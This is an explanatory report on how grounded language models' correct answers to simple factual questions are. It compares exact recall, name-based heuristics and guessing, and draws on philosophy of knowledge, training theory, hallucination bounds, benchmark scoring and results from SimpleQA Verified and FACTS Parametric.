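# How grounded are language models' correct answers to simple factual questions?

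## What it means for a correct answer to be grounded

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots like ChatGPT are built on one. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model will very likely continue with "Sweden". This is correct, since Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, was born there, but we can't tell from the word alone how the model arrived at it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sentence to make this point. The model may have learned an association between Lindgren, the relation "born in" and Sweden during training, and answering from that association is called exact fact recall. It may instead respond to the look of the name, since most people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden, and then the answer is heuristic. Or it may guess a place because the sentence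 calls for one, and happen to be right. Such a guess tends to change when someone rewords the question.

The difference between recalling a birthplace and guessing it from a surname shows up with other names. Charles Lindbergh's surname looks as Swedish as Lindgren's, but he was born in Detroit. Saynova and colleagues mention "Kye Ji-Su", which can lead a model to answer South Korea from the form of the name alone, and "Adam Doe was born in", which can lead it to answer London because training texts so often put London after "was born in". A model that relies on such cues will be right about many people without having stored anything about them. Saynova and colleagues also built a test that separates recall, heuristics and guesses.

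A grounded answer is one with a basis that supports it. That basis could be of different kinds, and understanding them requires knowing a little about how language models work.

### How a model produces a word

Strictly speaking, writes Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a language model is a function. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next:

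P(next token | all the tokens so far)

For the Lindgren sentence, the function gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. "Sweden" might get 0.7, "Stockholm" 0.05 and "the" 0.02 (invented figures). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

Nearly all current models compute this function with a transformer, a stack of layers that often number in the dozens. The program first turns each token into a long row of numbers, and every layer then revises these rows in two steps. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, so the row for "in" can take in information from the row for "Lindgren". The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. Researchers looking for where facts are stored have concentrated on the MLP sublayers in the middle of the stack. After the last layer,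 the program converts the row at the final position into the list of probabilities.

The layers' behavior depends on the weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities match the way real text continues. In fine-tuning, developers adjust them further with chosen examples and human ratings, so that the model answers questions and stops when it has answered. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. They contain everything the model retains from training, which is called its parametric memory. Nobody can read a table of authors and birthplaces directly from the weights, because the same weights are also used for grammar, style and arithmetic.

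An answer can also come from the context, which is the text the model receives with the question, including earlier turns of the conversation and any documents. A closed-book question comes with no documents and no search tool. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, and the model continues the combined text. Attention can then draw on the passages as it does on the question. The model's weights still process the whole prompt, so parametric memory can still affect the answer. The output is a single list of probabilities, which doesn't show how much of the 0.7 for "Sweden" came from the passage, from a stored fact or from the sound of the name.

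### Three senses of grounding

An answer can be grounded in a stored fact, meaning the model produced it by exact fact recall. To establish this, researchers have to test the model by rewording the question, swapping the names, or interfering with the model's layers while it computes the answer.

A correct answer can be grounded in a supplied text, which means that a passage in the context states or implies it. A reader can check this with only the passage and the answer, but the check doesn't show whether the model used the passage.

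A correct answer can also be grounded in a traceable source, which means that someone can get from the answer to an identifiable document that supports it. The document is usually a linked web page, but it can also be a text from the training set if the developer has published the training data.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where Lindgren was born, and the search program has fetched a publisher's page that lists her books but doesn't mention her birthplace. The model answers "Sweden" by exact fact recall and attaches a link to the page. The answer is grounded in a stored fact but not in the supplied text, so a reader can't confirm it by following the link.

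Other combinations are possible. If a user pastes in an unsigned note that gives Malmö as the birthplace of a novelist too obscure to appear in the model's training data, the text fully supports the answer "Malmö", but the model has no stored fact behind it and nobody could identify the source. If the link for Lindgren leads to a good encyclopedia entry, the reader can confirm the answer there, even if the model inferred the answer from her name and added the link afterwards. That would be a post-rationalised citation, because the model did not produce the answer from the cited passage, but it still helps a reader who only wants to check the fact.

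None of this guarantees truth, since parametric memory, the unsigned note and the encyclopedia can all be wrong. Philosophers also use the word in other ways. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call a model "grounded" when it has a connection to the world through perception, for instance a camera. That kind of connection is little help in answering where a writer who died in 2002 was born.

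### Definitions of knowledge and the lucky guess

Whether a model knows where Lindgren was born when its answer is grounded in a stored fact depends on what knowing requires. Philosophers have several accounts of this. Saynova and colleagues, drawing on work that applies these accounts to language models, note that most scholars want to rule out guesswork before they credit a model with knowledge. The accounts rule it out in different ways, and not all of them rule out answers based on the name cue.

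The simplest account of knowledge, which Crispin Sartwell defended in 1992, is that it is just true belief. Someone who believes that Hamburg is the capital of Germany doesn't know the capital, because the belief is false. Sartwell uses a strict notion of belief, so someone who merely guesses "Berlin" doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it either. For a model, this account would require a true answer and signs that the model holds to it, such as giving it a high probability, repeating it when the question is reworded and not agreeing with claims that contradict it.

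Hofweber and colleagues offer a way to measure how firmly a model holds to a claim. Ask it "Is it the case that Lindgren was born in Sweden?", add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, and divide by the total for assent and dissent together:

credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

If assent has probability 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Measuring credence this way and checking whether the answer changes when the question is reworded should catch most guesses. These checks won't catch a heuristic answer, because the name "Lindgren" may make "Sweden" highly probable under every wording. On the true-belief account, a model could therefore "know" Lindgren's birthplace without having stored any facts about her.

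The classical definition, which goes back to Plato, adds a third condition: knowledge is justified true belief. A lucky guess fails because the guesser has no reason for the answer. It is much harder to say what would justify a model's answer. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, considers external justification, such as a causal link between the fact and the statement, and internal justification, which means having reasons, and finds neither clearly present. He may be too strict about the external kind. When a model recalls a stored fact, a long causal chain runs from Lindgren's birth through the texts about her to the weights and the answer. An answer based on the name cue has no such chain, though it has a respectable statistical basis. A sensible person might infer "Sweden" from the name and be right, but most of us would hesitate to say that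 this person knew where she was born. Edmund Gettier made the general difficulty famous in 1963 with cases in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models take account of the quality of reasons. They gave two OpenAI models of 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, questions together with "coincidental" evidence, meaning passages that reach the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. On a set of science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 67% without evidence to 85% with coincidental evidence, about the same as with sound evidence (84%). This is unsurprising, because the coincidental passages also contain the answer. Confidence is a more informative measure, and the results for it were mixed. The model's stated confidence was 0.85 without evidence and 0.84 with coincidental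 evidence, well below the 0.94 it gave with sound evidence, so the quality of the reasons made some difference. But when the researchers derived confidence from token probabilities or repeated sampling, it rose slightly with coincidental evidence, and poor reasons had much the same effect as good ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

On a virtue account, such as Linda Zagzebski's, a belief counts as knowledge only if it arises from the exercise of an intellectual virtue. Someone who merely guesses correctly has not exercised one. To apply this account to a model, one would have to find out which of its trained abilities produced the answer and whether that ability suits the question. For example, inferring a person's birthplace from the nationality their surname suggests is a poor method, however often it gives the right answer.

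Timothy Williamson treats knowing as a primitive state of mind, which can't be defined as belief plus other conditions. On his view, a person can be in that state only if what they know is true, and someone who merely guesses correctly isn't in it. A model that knew facts in this sense would need a different kind of internal state for them than for its guesses and its use of cues. Correct answers could at most be evidence of such states, so finding out whether a model has them would require examining its internals.

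### Can a model believe anything?

All of these accounts except Williamson's treat belief as part of knowledge, and it is disputed whether language models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining falsely that one is a head chef. Pre-training shapes a model's internal states to predict text, so a state that predicts an error in the text is doing what it is supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the states of a model that has only been pre-trained are not beliefs, even if they amount to an accurate picture of the world. Fine-tuning may change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and the states can become beliefs.

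One weakness in the argument, which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, is that raters reward what they believe to be true. Another, for factual questions, is that the reward usually depends on the answer regardless of what produced it, so a rater who approves of "Sweden" strengthens the name cue along with the stored fact.

Others would draw the line elsewhere. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan wrote that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. He has since explained that he distrusts verdicts on what models are, though many took his remark as one, and that he would rather ask how we should use the words. He accepts talk of knowledge encoded in a bare model but finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) takes the opposite view, preferring beliefs "of" models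 to knowledge "in" them. It tests for beliefs by checking whether a model's answers are consistent, and whether changing one belief also changes those that follow from it while leaving unrelated ones alone. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, that one should ascribe a belief only where there is accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that a single verbal statement isn't enough.

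Broersen thinks that definitions of knowledge made for humans are the wrong tool for language models. He says a model has knowledge in the sense that a book does, without believing anything. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject even the weaker claim that models have "instrumental knowledge", arguing that it treats them as agents rather than as models.

### The case that reliable answers are enough

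*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that most people in this debate argue about one mental capacity at a time, and names Cappelen and Dever as the exception. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever hold that models have the full range of mental capacities. They start from the observation that ChatGPT gives the right answer when asked for the capital of France. They add the principle that anything that reliably gives right answers to a variety of questions about a subject has some knowledge of that subject. We apply this principle to one another every day, as teachers do when they set exams. Since whatever knows also believes, they conclude that models have beliefs too.

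Cappelen and Dever's principle treats a correct answer as evidence of knowledge. They do not claim that knowledge consists in answering correctly, and they allow that the inference can fail in a given case. They object to people who accept a model's answers but refuse, without giving a reason, to conclude that it knows them. If the model doesn't know the capital of Spain, they say, its correct answer looks like an unexplained fluke, and we would have no grounds for consulting it again.

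They answer the objection that a model has no justification by asking what evidence ChatGPT has that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. They suggest that its trained inclination to continue a text in a certain way is evidence for it, much as a speaker's trained sense that a sentence is ungrammatical is evidence for the speaker. They admit that the model's training differs from the speaker's and that the differences might matter. They think it is too simple to say that the training texts told ChatGPT the answer, because during training it did not yet understand English and so could not be told anything. They add that it knows things that were not in the texts and rejects things that were.

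For short factual answers the differences do seem to matter, because a correct answer can come from a heuristic rather than from knowledge or a fluke. A model that infers "Sweden" from Lindgren's surname isn't right by fluke, and the same inference will work for most Swedish-sounding names, but the model doesn't thereby know where Lindgren was born. Cappelen and Dever could reply that they ask for reliable answers to a *variety* of questions, and that a model relying on surnames would get Lindbergh wrong. That reply seems right, but it makes their principle much more demanding, because one correct answer, or even a hundred about people with telltale names, is no longer enough to conclude that the model knows.

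### Coming to know through a model

A person can learn from a source that has no knowledge itself. Hofweber and colleagues give the examples of a dictionary and of tracks in the snow, which show a walker which animals have passed. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes an extreme sceptical position, arguing that a model's sentences have no literal meaning because the right intentions are missing, but it still grants that users can get true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

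Tracks are informative because different animals, such as foxes and hares, leave different prints. Broersen claims something similar about language models, that their statements would have been different if the facts had been different. This is roughly right when a model recalls the exact fact. If Astrid Lindgren had been born in Denmark, her biographies would have said so, and the model's weights would probably hold "Denmark". The claim is wrong when the model infers her birthplace from her name, because a Danish-born Astrid Lindgren would have had the same name and the model would still have answered "Sweden". It is also wrong when the model guesses.

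A user who accepts the answer "Sweden" therefore has a true belief in every case, but has more than a true belief only if the model's answer depended on the fact. The user can't tell from the screen whether it did. A user who opens the linked encyclopedia entry and finds the birthplace there has their own evidence, and no longer needs to know how the model produced the answer.

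## Theory: how training stores facts and rewards guessing

Pre-training works by reducing the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each token of the training text:

loss = −log P(the token that actually came next | the tokens before it)

The loss is close to zero when the model gave that token a probability near 1, and it rises steeply as the probability approaches 0. It depends only on the probability, however the model arrived at it. If a text says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, a model that gave "Sweden" a probability of 0.9 because it had stored the fact has the same loss as one that gave it 0.9 because of her surname.

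### The best prediction about a stranger

When a text states the birthplace of someone the model has no information about, the model can still use the name and the words "was born in" to predict the birthplace. It achieves the lowest possible loss by matching the probability it gives each place to how often people with similar names were born there.

Here is an invented example. A model meets the names of 1,000 unfamiliar people, of whom 200 have Swedish-sounding names, and 90% of those 200 were born in Sweden. The model can't tell the 180 Swedes from the other 20. If it gives "Sweden" the same probability q for all of them, its average loss on the choice between Sweden and elsewhere is

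−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.33 for q = 0.9 and 0.47 for q = 0.99. The minimum is at q = 0.9, so training moves the model towards the true share. If the software always picks the most probable token, it will then answer "Sweden" for all 200 people and be right about 180 of them, even if the model has stored none of their birthplaces. (If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it will answer "Sweden" about 180 times and be right about 162 times.) For the other 800 people, the model can use whatever their names suggest or, if the names suggest nothing, the most common birthplaces in its training text.

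Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a small transformer as it moved from this kind of fallback to recall. They trained it on biographies of invented people whose birthplaces, employers and other attributes were drawn at random, so the relation gave a clue to the answer but the name did not. The model first learned how common each birthplace and each employer was. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible for a model that knows only those frequencies. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and the model began to learn who was born where only after it ended. During the plateau, the model's attention at the point where an answer was due shifted from the words expressing the relation to the person's name. When the researchers gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one, the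 plateau disappeared. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, saw the same order in a two-layer model with 256 subjects, which learned to give the right type of answer before the right answer.

As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people outside its training set, instead of returning to the general frequencies. It was less confident about these people than about those it had been trained on. The loss had never penalised these wrong answers, because the people they concerned never appeared in training. Ordinary training text introduces new names all the time, so large models may make this mistake less. Still, the argument from the loss describes the best possible predictor, and a real model can be much more certain than that predictor about an unfamiliar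 person.

### Two accounts of where a fact is stored

Theorists have two main accounts of how a transformer stores the facts it does learn. In the older one, the weights form an associative memory. Each fact has a key, which is a row of numbers standing for something like "Lindgren, birthplace", and a value, a row standing for "Sweden". The memory is a grid of weights that adds up the product of every value with its key:

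W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁ plus noise from the other facts, which is small when the keys are nearly at right angles to one another. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier proof by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way when its embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, are random and fixed. The number of attention or MLP weights the transformer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. A million people with ten attributes each make ten million facts, and doubling the number of people roughly doubles the weights needed.

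An experiment by Zucchet and colleagues fits this account. When they fine-tuned their model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, long before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed. An MLP with no attention lost accuracy in much the same way, which suggests that new key-value pairs were corrupting the old ones in the MLP layers.

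In the geometric account of Ravfogel and colleagues, training also shapes the embeddings, and the embedding of "Lindgren" itself carries her birthplace, her occupation and her other attributes. A small MLP only has to select the one that the question asks for. Their theorem concerns N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs every subject with a different answer from one shared pool. It states that some one-layer transformer answers all N × R questions correctly with

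embedding length = 6R log₂N + 1

and an MLP whose width grows only in proportion to R log N. For 4,096 subjects and 8 relations the length is 577, and doubling the number of subjects adds just 48.

The proof builds such a model. It divides each subject's embedding into R blocks, each holding a code of +1s and −1s for one answer. The relation's embedding holds the number of the block that contains the requested answer. Attention adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives the codes for all the answers along with that block number. In all blocks except that one, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from each entry and from its negative. The results are all below zero, so the MLP's units turn them into zeros, leaving only the code for the requested answer.

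The construction needs more parameters than the logarithm suggests, because every subject needs its own row in the embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total number of parameters is similar, since their construction moves the facts from the MLP into the table. It also assumes that each subject is a single token, whereas most people's names take several. And a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them.

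They therefore trained small models on 4,096 subjects with randomly assigned answers. A length of 128 was enough to learn 16 relations perfectly with trainable embeddings, but the models needed 512 when the embeddings were frozen at random values. In a more telling experiment, they froze a model whose embeddings had been trained, shuffled which answers belonged to which subjects, and wrote the new answers into the subject embeddings with a formula based on how the old embeddings encoded theirs. The model reached what they call "substantial accuracy" on the new pairings with no retraining, whereas accuracy should have been at chance if the MLP had stored the old ones. When they repeated the test on a model trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was near chance. So the MLP had learned a general way of selecting answers, at least in models that could store the facts in their embeddings.

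The frozen-embedding models could also learn all the facts, so a transformer can evidently store them in either way. A large model may well mix the two, assembling a representation of the person over several layers and looking up attributes along the way. Experiments that interfere with real models are a better way to test this. Where the facts are stored makes little difference to grounding, because embeddings are weights too, and an answer read from either place is grounded in a stored fact.

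The geometric account suggests that a model could give a correct answer by retrieving the wrong fact. Ravfogel and colleagues tested models whose embeddings were too short for the number of facts. At a length of 48, with 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with the 0.37% expected by chance. A model making this kind of error might be asked for the country of Lindgren's birth and retrieve the country of her death. Both are Sweden, so the answer would pass as correct.

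### When a question can reach a stored fact

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each six sentences long and covering birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained models on all the biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of question about the other half, whose details had appeared only in the biographies.

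When each person had only one biography and the sentences always came in the same order, the models learned the texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, and most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes through the biographies fixed this. In this report's terms, the models had encoded the facts but couldn't recall most of them when questioned.

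Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. Each kind of variety also helped on its own. Accuracy was 41% with five differently worded biographies in a fixed sentence order, and 70% with five shufflings of the same six sentences.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a person's attributes from the model's internal states at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe placed near the name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time. The probe succeeded only after the model had read everything that came before the employer. The model had in effect learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, and had not associated Meta with the name. A question gives only the name,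 so it lacked the other details the model needed to recall the employer. When the model had trained on five varied, shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name.

Two other findings make the problem look less severe for models trained on real text. Accuracy on people with a single biography also improved when the training set included "celebrities" with many varied biographies, and the internet has many such people. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pre-training rather than saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the untested half correctly, even with single biographies.

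Vasudeva and colleagues found that a model's access to a fact can also depend on the form of the prompt. Their model recalled facts from prompts that resembled its training text but scored close to zero on bare lists of pairs, the equivalent of "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon," where it had to infer from the examples that a country was wanted. After fine-tuning on such lists for half the subjects, the model could also recall facts about the rest. In Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography experiment, fine-tuning on half the people had almost no effect on recall for the others. The results probably differ because Vasudeva and colleagues generated fresh sequences throughout training, so their model saw each fact in many contexts and linked it to the subject from the start.

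A model that has stored a person's birthplace but can't retrieve it will normally still answer, and it can guess from the person's name. That guess could be right even though the model didn't use the stored fact. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because the invented people's names were unrelated to their birthplaces.

### Why facts seen once imply errors

Some facts never reach the weights because they never appeared in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate from this, extending an argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Both papers rely on an estimate developed by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species the birdwatcher hasn't seen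 before. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthdays it gives only once, then about a fifth of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays it doesn't give at all. A model that imitates the text will produce birthdays for those people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may well get those particular facts right.

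The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. Birthdays have m = 364. If s is 0.2 and there are a billion examples, the second and third terms each take off about 0.005, which leaves a minimum of 0.19 − δ. With only a million examples the third term is 0.12 and the minimum drops to about 0.08 − δ.

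A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. The theorem only needs δ to be small at one threshold, meaning that answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m should be about as common in its own output as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training brings this about, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling a group of probabilities up or down. Zucchet and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since they found overconfidence about people from outside the training population, but the theorem doesn't apply to those people. A large δ would only weaken the theorem's guarantee, not make the model more accurate.

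The theorem also assumes that answers are random, with no pattern that would help a model work out the ones it hasn't seen. This is reasonable for birthdays, but names give clues to birthplaces, so a model can make fewer errors on birthplaces than the theorem's minimum. The extra correct answers it gets this way have no stored fact behind them. The minimum also shrinks when there are fewer possible answers. With ten plausible wrong answers, 2/m is 0.2, which cancels the whole minimum in the example above. The theorem is therefore of little use for questions with few possible answers, where a guess is most likely to be right.

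The result covers models that have only been pre-trained. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Fine-tuning could teach a language model to do something similar, so they also ask why fine-tuning so often fails to do this.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

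Their explanation is that developers tune and compare models on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a birthplace correctly. Its expected score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

while admitting ignorance scores 0. Any chance of being right, however small, makes guessing the better policy. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". Search tools don't remove the incentive, since a model whose search has turned up nothing still does better to guess.

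They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) The same 20% guess now has an expected score of

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

and the model should say that it doesn't know. A model that is 75% sure breaks even, and above that it should answer.

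The incentive is real, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much guessing it causes or test whether their proposed scoring would reduce guessing. The scoring also works only if a model can estimate fairly well how likely its answer is to be correct. They reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pre-training, but less well after reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning. In a worse example, from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

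The penalty also doesn't discourage ungrounded answers that are very likely to be right, such as some guesses based on surnames. In the invented example, "Sweden" is right 90% of the time, so with a penalty of 3 it earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. Inferring birthplaces from names therefore still improves a model's score. Raising the threshold to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9, but even then the method breaks even. A test could penalise it more heavily by including more people like Charles Lindbergh, whose names suggest the wrong country.

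### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. Zucchet and colleagues' model had 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and Allen-Zhu and Li's largest had 682 million, while DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. Some of the results do seem to carry over to larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group has since confirmed theirs on Llama-7B, which was pre-trained on ordinary text. Scale is probably a smaller problem than the random assignment of attributes. Random assignment made the results clear, because a correct answer about an invented person had to come from storage or luck, but it also ruled out the most interesting alternative, that a model infers the answer from cues in the person's name. Experiments of this kind therefore can't estimate what share of a deployed model's correct answers come from name cues, and neither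 can the theorems, which assume that there are no such cues.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for their geometric structure in five pre-trained models with between half a billion and about 14 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict attributes of real people, such as birthplace, occupation and language, from a model's internal state at the person's name, and tested them on people the probes hadn't seen. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right answer first out of the model's whole vocabulary for 58% to 66% of the facts, depending on the model. These results don't show that the models use this information to answer questions, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their evidence from real models correlational.

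The name cue is a problem here too, because a probe that had learned to associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden would also do well on people it hadn't seen. The probes' mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) for people was already 0.44 at the input embeddings, compared with 0.69 at the best layer. At the input, the model has not yet combined the parts of the name or retrieved any facts about the person. Some of that 0.44 may come from attributes with only a few common values, and some from surnames so distinctive that their tokens carry facts about one famous person. But some of it probably comes from what a surname suggests about where someone is from.

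## Question-only tests: recall, surface cues and guesses

Counting a model's correct answers to closed-book questions can overstate how many facts it has stored, because it may have guessed some answers from surface cues such as a person's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) illustrate this in *E-BERT* with an imagined quiz. A contestant who claims to know a lot of facts correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but then gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The contestant scores 50%, but the second answer makes it doubtful that they knew the first. BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, gave exactly these two answers.

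Accuracy scores count "French" as correct no matter how the model produced it. They also miss facts that a model has stored but can't recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes recall as the bottleneck for factual accuracy.

### Two current benchmarks

Developers now mostly use closed-book tests with hard questions, which are also harder to guess. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 set of 4,326 short questions. A typical question asks for the day, month and year of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's birth. The researchers removed near-duplicates (SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose sources conflicted, and balanced the types of answer. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7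 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions on things that many users look up. Every answer is in Wikipedia, so a model has very likely seen it in training. Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions that five open models all failed to answer without a search tool. Half of the questions are private, and Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in charge of the private half and the testing.

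Both benchmarks make guessing harder. FACTS Parametric has no yes/no questions, because a model could guess the answer. In SimpleQA Verified, a reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as "not attempted" and earns no credit. Many of the answers are also hard to guess. For example, a random guess at the day Racim was born, given only the decade, has about one chance in 3,650 of being right.

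Selecting questions that other models got wrong probably helps too. If a person's surname pointed to the right answer, at least one of those models would probably have used it, and the question would have been less likely to be selected. But this only removes cues that those models use. One question in FACTS Parametric asks who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. A model that has often seen Tommy Morgan's name near the word "harmonica" could answer correctly without having stored anything about that recording. Neither benchmark includes several wordings of the same question, which might expose such an answer.

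The scores below are for models without search tools. (With tools, models score close to 100% on SimpleQA Verified.)

| Benchmark and model | Correct, all questions | Correct, attempted questions | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA Verified, September 2025** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 64.5% |
| **FACTS Parametric, December 2025** | | | |
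| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 35.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% |

Claude Opus 4 answered only about a third of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, but when it did answer, it was right as often as GPT-5. Its low overall accuracy therefore partly reflects how often it declined, and a model that never declines will have some lucky guesses among its correct answers. Haas and colleagues rank models by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which for Claude Opus 4 is

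F1 = 2 × 19.2 × 54.1 / (19.2 + 54.1) = 28.3

This discourages only guesses that are unlikely to be right. An extra guess raises a model's expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 is 55.6, the threshold is about 28%.

The newest of these scores date from December 2025, and current models may well do better. Epoch AI, a research institute, also runs the test on models it selects, but its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports plain accuracy instead of F1. On 27 August 2026 it began telling models not to abstain and retired the scores it had measured without this instruction. Its current scores are therefore not comparable with those in the table, and they will include guesses on questions that a model would otherwise have declined to answer. Epoch AI also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, is contaminated, meaning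 that its training data included material from the test. Such a model may have stored the answers, but its score would be a poor guide to what else it has stored.

### Name cues and prompt cues

Researchers first measured surface cues on LAMA, a much easier test introduced by *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It turns facts into sentences with a blank, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". BERT filled in enough of the blanks to raise hopes that language models could replace databases of facts.

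Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers could be guessed from the subject's name. Their first filter deleted every question whose answer was part of the name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For the second filter, they asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among its top three predictions. This removed more than half of the questions about native language and nationality. The accuracy of the smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both.

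The deleted questions seem to have been easy mainly for a model that could read the subjects' names, rather than easier in general. The researchers also tested BERT with each name replaced by a row of numbers that a separate program had learned from Wikipedia, which gave BERT information about the subject without showing how the name was spelled. The same two filters then lowered accuracy only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

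The rest of the sentence can give away the answer too. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid the subject from BERT, leaving only "___ was born in ___", and compared its predictions with those it made with the subject included. The two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the 41 relations they tested. They call this "guided guessing", because the prompt largely fixes the range of answers and the subject has only a moderate influence on which one BERT picks.

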